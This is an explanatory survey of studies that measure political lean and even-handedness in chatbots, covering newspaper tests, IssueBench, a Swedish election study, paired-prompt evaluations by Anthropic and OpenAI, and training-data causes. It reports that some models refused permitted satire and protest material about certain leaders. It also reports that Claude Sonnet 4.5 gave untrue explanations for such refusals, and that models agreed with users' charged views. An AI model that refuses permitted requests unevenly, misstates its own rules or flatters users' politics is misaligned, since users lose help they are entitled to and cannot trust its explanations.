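GPT-5.5 gave exclusively right-leaning arguments in just one answer. In other answers, it argued for abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and never gave only right-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Arya's result is the most surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the model as built on conservative principles.

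The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be chance. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain, because Claude and Grok differ by only one answer out of 30. If we treat the questions as a sample of those the Post could have asked, Claude's 43% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Schaul also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model code the replies, which agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. The shares stayed fairly stable. This shows that the models answered consistently under that prompt, but we don't know what they would write under another.

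OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers from their models, and Anthropic said that Claude generally has more room for context when it discusses politics. Thirty words is about two sentences, so a model that gives each side one sentence has no space left to explain either.

Counting the sides an answer presents also favours some answers that few people would call good. When models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. This measure classes Gemini's answer as balanced and a plain "no" as left-wing.

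### Changing the prompt and the questions

The analyst whose LessWrong post re-examines this test ran it again with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed its unusual features one after another. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, coded the answers, after matching the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. The shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments were:

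| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

With the Post's full prompt, the analyst got a similar result for GPT-5.5 and 38.0% for Claude, so a difference in coding probably doesn't explain the later drops. In the last row, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time, and Claude did so every time.

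For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit lowered the share by 18 points, and removing the rest of the system prompt lowered it by another 28. The second drop is odd because the remaining instructions had no political content. The analyst tested them one at a time, and the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level. This may be because the ban used the word "essay", which suggests writing that argues for one side. Rephrasing the instruction without that word appeared to reduce the effect, though these comparisons were within the margin of error.

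The last row removes questions instead of instructions. Only 19 of the 30 questions met the analyst's rule that a substantial minority of each party must favour its side's answer. Without a system prompt, 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 one-sided left-leaning answers and all 14 of Claude's were to the 11 excluded questions.

The exclusion suits a test of partisan slant, but the fall from 34.0% to 15.8% comes from a narrower definition of slant, whereas the earlier falls came from changes in what the model wrote.

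### Giving both sides and still choosing one

A commenter on the reanalysis made the opposite objection to the Post's measure. A model could always mention arguments from both sides but pick the left-wing policy every time it has to choose. It would get a perfect score for balance, but it would be strange to call it neutral.

The analyst had tried to catch this with two stricter measures. One recorded whether an answer preferred the left's arguments or gave the right's no real substance. The other judged the answer's overall leaning from the amount and quality of evidence, the framing, the hedges and concessions, and any final recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did the scoring, and the analyst checked a sample. For the 95 answers each model gave to the 19 remaining questions, the results were:

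| Stricter measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| No substantive right-leaning arguments | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| At least somewhat left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Solidly left overall | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These results change the picture of GPT-5.5 considerably, making it a milder version of the commenter's imaginary model. It usually gave the right's arguments when it had the space, then sided with the left in about two thirds of its answers. Most of these answers were only moderately left of centre, but a user who read a dozen of them would probably notice the pattern.

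Claude's answers were even-handed overall in 81.1% of cases, and the few that leaned left did so only moderately. The objection still has some force here, because a model that declines to choose might pick the left's option under pressure, as an earlier Claude model did on the Political Compass Test. Another commenter replied that such tests bring out a latent tendency, but users are affected by how well the model compensates for it in conversation. Both can be right, since they are describing different behavior. The choice made under pressure matters more to a company building a voting adviser on the model, while a student asking about the death penalty is affected more by the ordinary answer.

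Slanted questions skew even the stricter scores. One question asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Most conservatives would say they support academic freedom too, so a centrist answer could easily score as left-leaning. The analyst added the measure of overall leaning partly for this reason.

The graders also applied different standards for "both sides". In the original coding, Fable 5 counted some answers as covering both sides when they mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little credence, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored them as left-only. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with Sol in 90.2% of the disputed cases, and the analyst agreed with Sol in 19 of 20 sampled cases. Nearly all the disputed answers were written without the word limit, so a more lenient rule would have made the first drop in the table larger.

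### Default stances on 212 issues

Thirty questions are too few to show where a slant appears. IssueBench covers 212 issues, though with older models, such as GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek V3. Röttger and colleagues collected the texts in November 2024 and July 2025. Each of the ten models had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 issues. Its texts were mostly in favour on 67, mostly against on 44 and mostly neutral on 69.

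Many of these defaults are unobjectionable. GPT-4o mini wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the subjects it wrote about most favourably included gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. A user who asked for a blog post on either subject without specifying a position would usually get one that argued in favour.

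The wording of an issue may explain some of the difference. The five issues on which neutral text was most dominant included "the ethics of abortion", "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI". A survey of arguments is a natural response to a request about the "ethics" or "impact" of something. "Helping the homeless", one of the most favourably treated issues, describes a good deed, and a request about "public spending on homelessness" might have produced more mixed answers.

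A consistent stance on an issue is not yet a partisan lean. To measure that, the researchers compared the models with American voters on the 20 issues that also appeared on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, for voters and for a model's texts, and averaged the distance between the two:

D = (1/20) Σ |m(i) − v(i)|

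Here m(i) is the model's position on issue i and v(i) is the position of one party's voters, both on a scale from −1 to +1. The average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans, and the models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. On same-sex marriage, for example, every model scored above +0.9, while Republicans were at −0.24.

The direction is clear for these issues, but they are a small and unrepresentative set, and the website's users chose to take part. The models also looked more extreme than either party on eight issues. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models were at about −0.5. That comparison is a little unfair, because a party contains people who disagree with one another. A model that adds the same mild preference to text after text will score near the end of this scale.

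Models from different companies wrote very similarly. The main exception was the topic of China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about the country's internet restrictions and favourably about its political system, while the American models were more critical of both.

### Swedish issues and eight parties

Bruinsma, Röttger and colleagues, working in a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, adapted IssueBench for the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting-advice tools and added ten issues of their own. Combining these with 77 writing tasks and three wordings gave 24,717 Swedish requests for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, the current ChatGPT model and Grok 4.3.

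Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from +2 (only the case for) to −2 (only the case against). They then averaged the scores, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position was:

b = (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

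The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. So Grok took the conservative side both times, opposing one proposal and supporting the other. It also wrote more favourably than the others about deporting people with dual citizenship, prison sentences for children, and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. The Post's test of the same Grok version fits this pattern. The Decoder notes that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments on many topics but only right-leaning ones on transgender rights.

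The other models' scores on the two gender proposals are puzzling because the models wrote in favour of both a reform that progressives want and the repeal of one that progressives support. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 issues when the wording was neutral, probably because the supposedly neutral wording still invited arguments in favour. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows this instruction will argue for the euro. This resembles acquiescence on a questionnaire. It also affects Grok's high scores, since Grok wrote only in favour on 50 issues, more than any other model. Its opposition to a third legal gender is therefore better evidence of a lean than its support for deportation.

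By contrast, ChatGPT's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 issues, so a Swedish user who asked it for an article would usually have got a balanced one. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 had looked like the most one-sided model. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and they also differed in language, tasks and length.

The researchers also compared the models with the eight parties in parliament, whose positions the voting-advice tools had coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Bruinsma concludes in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) that the models support no party and tend to write from near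 the centre of Swedish politics.

That description is fair, but the measure makes such a result likely. No party has a position of zero, so a model that wrote balanced text on every topic would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the one with the mildest coded views. All the distances in the study were between 1.45 and 1.92. A model with strong left-wing views on welfare and strong right-wing views on crime could get similar results. The differences between Grok and the other models are more informative than any model's distance from a party. Grok was further than the others from the Left Party and the Greens, and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

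People had not finished checking the grader when the paper came out. This matters more here than for IssueBench because the texts are in Swedish. Each request was also a single message, without the earlier conversation that a regular user's chatbot might take into account.

### Refusing to criticise a leader

Both studies exclude refusals when measuring a model's position. This has little effect when refusals are rare, as in Sweden, where they made up 0.9% of the texts. But a model can also favour one side by declining to write for the other. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines whether models do this when asked to criticise governments. The board reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through an independent trust. It tested ten models, one of them Meta's, and states that Meta had no part in the research.

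In March 2026, the researchers asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. This compares restrictive governments with permissive ones, several of them outside the West. The researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia, directly to the underlying models rather than through a chatbot.

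The coding rules counted some answers as refusals even without an explicit refusal, such as a flyer that praised its target or a limerick that mentioned no fault. Seven model classifiers, one for each type of request, applied these rules and matched human judgments on 97% of a test sample.

The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive governments and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The average conceals very different behaviour:

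| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two Google models are at opposite ends of this comparison, so the company that made a model is a poor guide to its result. A place's laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

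The models' explanations were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against the Saudi crown prince, sometimes with the explanation that it makes no such material about any political leader. But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A tester who had asked only about Xi would have recorded the refusals as a general rule, which the model did not follow.

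The Oversight Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, which the models refused to give 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Counting both kinds of answer as favourable to the government would give a confusing result. Of the 232 answers against protesting a restrictive government, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. Many of the answers against protesting restrictive governments look more like safety advice to the user than approval of the government.

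DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to explain that way. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an opinion in all 60 cases, and every opinion favoured the Chinese authorities, including those on whether the authorities were doing a good job.

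## Comparing a model's replies to opposite requests

The Oversight Board found uneven treatment by asking for the same flyers and limericks about different leaders. The same approach works for party politics. A tester sends a model two requests that differ only in the political side they take, then judges the help in each reply against the other. The tester never asks for the model's opinion.

### One pair, worked through

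Suppose a tester asks a chat model to argue that a new health law strengthens medical care and, in a fresh conversation, to argue that the same law weakens it. The first reply is three paragraphs long and cites insurance figures and a study of hospital visits. The second opens with a warning that many experts disagree, then gives four short bullet points and no evidence. The model attempted both tasks, and every sentence may be true, but it gave the law's opponents much less help.

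The comparison cancels out some habits that distort other tests. A model that always writes briefly or adds a caveat will do so in both replies. A model that tends to go along with the user can appear to hold a political view on a questionnaire, but here it will argue once for the law and once against it.

The two requests have to be fair opposites, though. If good studies show that the law extended insurance coverage, a model asked to argue that the law reduced coverage would have to make up evidence to match the evidence in its other reply. "Strengthens" and "weakens" are safer words, since supporters can point to coverage and opponents to cost or waiting times.

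### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic has reported results from paired requests for each of its models since February 2025. In November 2025 it automated the test and published the requests and the grading instructions. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the set has 1,350 pairs, mostly about current American politics, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

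Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three criteria:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get helpful replies, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

The pair about the health law would fail on even-handedness. Only the reply against the law would count as acknowledging the other side, and neither reply would count as a refusal. If the model had refused both requests, it would have treated the two sides alike, but the pair should still fail on even-handedness because neither user would have gotten any help.

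The even-handedness scores were:

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

If we treat the pairs as independent, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 is larger than that, but the models ran under different conditions. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Grok also had its reasoning mode on, and Claude did not. Anthropic describes the top four as similarly even-handed, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Llama 4's result is different because it failed about 460 pairs.

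Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which would have ranked it below Grok 4 and Llama 4, and corrected the figure eleven days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5% and Sonnet 4.5 at 3%, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

Including opposing perspectives more often is not always better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. Caveats are a sign of bias when a model adds them mainly to one side's essays, but the overall rate doesn't show how they are split between the sides.

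The even-handedness score has no direction either. Let L be the number of pairs in which the left-leaning request got better help, R the number in which the right-leaning one did, and N the total. Leaving aside pairs in which neither side got proper help:

even-handedness = 1 − (L + R)/N

lean = (L − R)/N

A model with an even-handedness score of 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. Its lean is zero if it favours each side in 34 of those pairs, but 5% if it favours the left in all 68. Llama 4 scored 66%, so it often treated the two sides differently, but it did not necessarily lean left or right.

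### How far the graders agree

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on the even-handedness of 94% of pairs, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation.

These percentages look better than they are because most pairs pass. Two graders who passed pairs at random, but at the right overall rate, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

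κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The six models scored 89.5% on average. If both graders pass that share of pairs, they will agree by chance on about 81% of pairs (0.895² + 0.105²). An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of about 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human graders' 85% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.20, if a similar share of pairs passed in their evaluation. This low value suggests that people find it hard to judge whether two political essays are equally good.

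The graders' overall scores for the six models also correlated well, at more than .99 between the two Claude graders and .86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With so few models, one outlier such as Llama 4 can produce much of a correlation. The graders also disagreed most about Llama 4. In the appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was clearly more persuasive, with deeper arguments or better evidence.

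A stricter grader may be right, since the test should detect unequal persuasiveness. Part of the difference may be technical. Sonnet 4.5's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts, with a threshold for passing. GPT-5's probabilities were not available, so the researchers used the verdict it wrote and could not set the same threshold. The choice of grader is unlikely to explain why Llama 4 came last, but it could easily change the order of models two or three points apart.

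### OpenAI's five versions of each question

A month before Anthropic, OpenAI published an evaluation that also varies the politics of the request. Each of its 100 topics has five questions: a neutral one, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

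Anthropic's grader is given both replies in a pair, whereas OpenAI's scores each reply separately, from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, checks for the five faults described earlier. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity and used them to develop and check the grading. OpenAI's method shows what kind of bias a model has, but it requires someone to decide what an objective answer looks like, a problem that paired requests avoid.

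OpenAI found little or no bias in replies to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in replies to charged ones. When replies were biased, the models most often stated personal opinions, covered only one side or used language that amplified the user's slant. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. In every model family, charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This is the closest the evaluation comes to measuring a partisan lean, and it suggests that the models were more easily drawn into agreeing with a user's charged views when those views were liberal.

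GPT-5's 30% improvement was small in absolute terms. The highest scores OpenAI gives for the earlier models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% fall is only 0.03 or 0.04 on the full scale. It could still matter to users if it came mostly from the charged questions, where GPT-5 did better than the earlier models. But OpenAI built the evaluation for training as well as testing, and used GPT-5 as the grader. Some of the improvement may come from training towards the same standard, or from GPT-5 rating answers in its own style as more neutral. Adding a grader from another company would help to check for the second effect.

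### The estimate for all ChatGPT replies

OpenAI applied the same grading method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies show any sign of political bias.

The denominator includes recipes, code and everything else people ask ChatGPT for. OpenAI says the figure is low partly because politically slanted requests are rare. A user who discusses politics needs to know what share of political replies are biased, and calculating that from the overall figure requires knowing how common political conversations are.

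Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 5.75% of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's replies were political, and all the biased replies were among them, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 575 political replies was biased. This is only an illustration, because ChatGPT's users may talk about politics more or less than Claude's do. OpenAI's estimate would still allow up to 100,000 biased replies in every billion replies of all kinds.

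One in 575 is still very low compared with other results for OpenAI's models. In the LessWrong reanalysis of the Washington Post test, GPT-5.5 sided with the left in about two thirds of its answers to 19 policy questions. That test used a later model and asked questions that invited a position, while many political conversations involve looking up a fact or a candidate.

The estimate probably also depends on how high a political reply has to score before it counts as biased, since even the reference answers don't score zero on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI doesn't give that threshold or the sample size. The evaluation also leaves out behaviour tied to web search, which affects the sources a model chooses when someone asks about the news.

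Grading replies one at a time can also miss bias that a pair reveals. A grader who sees only four bullet points against a health law might consider them an acceptable short answer, without knowing that the request to defend the law got three paragraphs. If ChatGPT consistently gave one side slightly weaker help, few individual replies would look biased.

### Scores in 2026

Anthropic has repeated its paired test on later models, and the scores are now close to the maximum. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. According to its June system card, Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and refused 4.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the three.

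Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows a clearer change. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23, a drop too large to be sampling error. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. With the Claude app's system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models. The instruction may therefore hide differences that appear without it.

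Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October the company was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

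On the full set, a score of 99% would mean about 14 failures in 1,350 pairs. In 2025, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs they both graded, which would be 108 pairs in a set this size, so the test can no longer usefully rank the best models. It can still be used to identify a poor model or a weakness in a particular kind of task, as with Mythos 5's funny stories. These results cover only Claude models, so they don't show whether the 2025 gaps between companies have closed.

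The rise since 2025 is hard to interpret as a trend. The June card mentions a change in how replies in unusual formats are graded, which slightly altered older models' scores, and Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the comparison because it had not retested that model. Reasoning before the answer made no significant difference in 2025 but improved all three models' scores in June 2026. The requests have also been public since November 2025, so later models may have been trained on them.

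### Companies that grade themselves

Both companies design their own tests and use their own models as graders, so they could favor their own products. Anthropic's 2025 results are somewhat reassuring because its grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Publishing the requests also lets outsiders repeat the test. But a company can still choose which faults count, and Anthropic concedes that other measures could give quite different results. It also points out that adding criteria makes the test harder for any model to pass, so a score of 99% depends partly on how strict the company made the test.

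The Stochastic Parrot ran an outside check with 36 pairs of its own. A Qwen grader passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while a Gemini grader passed each on 35. These results support Anthropic's claim that its models are even-handed, but the sample is far too small to confirm 99%, since even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

The same check showed a sharper contrast in GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In ten repeats of each version, the model declined a request for an email involving a Republican neighbour seven times and the same request involving a Democratic neighbour once. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Because the result comes from only one of the requests the site retested, it justifies a larger test but not a general conclusion about the model.

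### Calm prompts and American politics

In a Hacker News discussion, a commenter objected that Anthropic's requests all "feel very calm and rational". Many begin with phrases such as "Explain why some believe". Angry users may not write like that, and OpenAI's results suggest that anger matters. A model could pass every polite pair and still agree too readily with an angry user from one political side.

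OpenAI found that neutral and mildly slanted questions resemble typical use of ChatGPT, so calm requests may represent most conversations fairly well, but they are less useful for finding a model's worst behaviour. Anthropic's test also stops after one reply, so it can't detect a model that starts out balanced but drifts towards the user's side over a long argument.

The 1,350 pairs also count equally, whether the task is a joke or an evaluation of evidence, and Anthropic did not weight topics by their importance to the public. It lists following the news, researching policy, learning about candidates and finding government services among the political uses of Claude. An improvement in funny stories raises the score as much as the same improvement in factual analysis, although it may affect far fewer people.

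Results from American politics may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI reports early signs that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions, but models could make the same kinds of mistake everywhere and still favour different sides in different countries. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test of American politics but far more in the Oversight Board's, especially when the target was a restrictive government. The two tests also used different tasks and system prompts, so country may not explain the whole gap, but this uneven treatment was not apparent from the American score.

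### Equal help and a one-sided choice

A model can help both sides equally and still lean when it has to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, yet it was the furthest left of 26 models on both axes of the Political Compass Test. The even-handedness score rates the help a model gives each side, not the positions it chooses itself.

Developers can reply that their models seldom have to choose. Anthropic found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations in its October sample. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, the Claude models Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also declined to answer 7 and 6 of 24 yes-or-no prompts, respectively. When either model refused to give a one-word answer, it did so for both sides of the same question.

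People seek such advice more in some contests than in others. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that politics came up in about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and on ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Voters in these contests often know little about the candidates, so a model's suggestion could carry more weight. A user who asks for a recommendation hasn't taken a side, so there is no opposite request to compare. A tester could instead describe invented voters with different views and check whether the model's advice fits each of them, as Brandl and colleagues did in Denmark.

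## Where the lean comes from and how easily it moves

A political score is better evidence of a disposition when something in the model's training accounts for it. Borsboom's standard, which Lin follows, requires that a change in the attribute cause a change in the score. The most useful experiments therefore change one part of a model's training, keep the rest the same, and check whether the model's answers change. Only developers can retrain the large commercial models, so much of the evidence comes from small open models or from comparisons of finished models.

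### Political text in the training data

In an early experiment, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media posts (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). The models' Political Compass scores tended to move towards the politics of the text, though most of the shifts were small.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, similarly gave a newer open model extra pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state. The model then gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders. They also found state-scripted material in existing training datasets, and commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence that pretraining text can change political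 answers, but it doesn't explain why models lean left on rent or abortion.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for that lean in the training data of three open models. They sampled documents from each dataset and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the two breaking ties.

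| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example replies | Later training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Later training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

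Political text is a small part of every dataset, and left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text in all of them. In validation, the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' stances, and found an average correlation of .88. This is weaker evidence that models copy the stances in their training data than it looks, because the four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at .96 on average. A model's stances would therefore probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The researchers say that the correlations don't establish a cause.

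### Base models and their chat versions

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat models built from them in three open model families. The base models scored around zero on its measure of political bias, and the chat models were significantly further left. This suggests that pretraining text alone did not produce the lean.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports a similar comparison, using policy questions from American election surveys. Each model answered five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. On the scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The chat versions were further left than the base models by:

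| Model family | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Qwen shifted on the 2022 questions by almost half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. All three chat versions ended up close to the average strong Democrat.

But base models are hard to test. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that they often write incoherently or ignore instructions, and that this noise can hide a lean. Neutral later training could then seem to create a lean just by making the model answer properly. In the American comparison, the researchers had to exclude a fourth family because its base model always chose the first option. The three remaining base models' most common answer stayed the same more than 85% of the time when the options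 were reordered, so order effects can't explain their central scores. But their answers mixed liberal and conservative positions almost evenly and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter's, while the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

Some base models already lean left. Llama 3.1 70B's base version scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model had the same pattern of stances as its chat versions, but weaker. Pretraining probably gives many models a slight lean, which later training strengthens and makes more consistent. OLMo 3 is the only model family for which the researchers could compare every training stage with the data used in it.

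*The Neutral Mask* disputes that chat models lean left. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates partisanship from a model's internal activity. The chat model wrote balanced text, but its internal scores clustered around 0.169, slightly on the Republican side of the probe's boundary. The paper suggests that other studies may have found a left lean because they forced models to choose an answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since IssueBench found that models wrote from positions closer to Democrats' without being forced to choose. The probe's boundary, at zero, is also just the line that best separated its training examples, which needn't be the political centre.

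### Example replies, raters and truthfulness

Any part of later training could strengthen a lean, and human raters are one possible source. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than the opinions of base models were. Those models are now obsolete, and they differed from the base models in more than the feedback. Raters could have this effect without anyone intending it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that they may follow the norms of their culture or guess what their employer wants.

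The more recent *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through each stage of later training and found that example replies mattered more than ratings. The replies largely set a model's values, and three methods of training on a standard set of preferences then changed those values very little. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, were more often neutral, while those trained on another dataset, Alpaca, tended to support whatever was under discussion. A model can therefore pick up another model's political manner by training on its replies.

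Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the politics of the examples directly. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and set some aside for testing. They wrote 25 variants of each remaining question and trained three base models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% Democratic answers. They scored each model by its agreement with Democrats:

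A = n(D) / (n(D) + n(R))

Here n(D) and n(R) are the numbers of answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model's answers match the Democratic majority on 90 questions and the Republican majority on 10. Its score is 0.90, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.20.

Liu and colleagues found amplification in every model and with every training method when the test questions had the same meaning as the training questions. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed it. The preference also spread to questions left out of training, as one would expect if the model had learned a general tendency rather than a list of answers. On these questions, the effect grew as the Democratic share rose from 30% to 70% and levelled off outside that range. About 86% of the political documents among OLMo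 3's example replies lean left, well above 70%, though politically slanted documents are not the same as survey answers.

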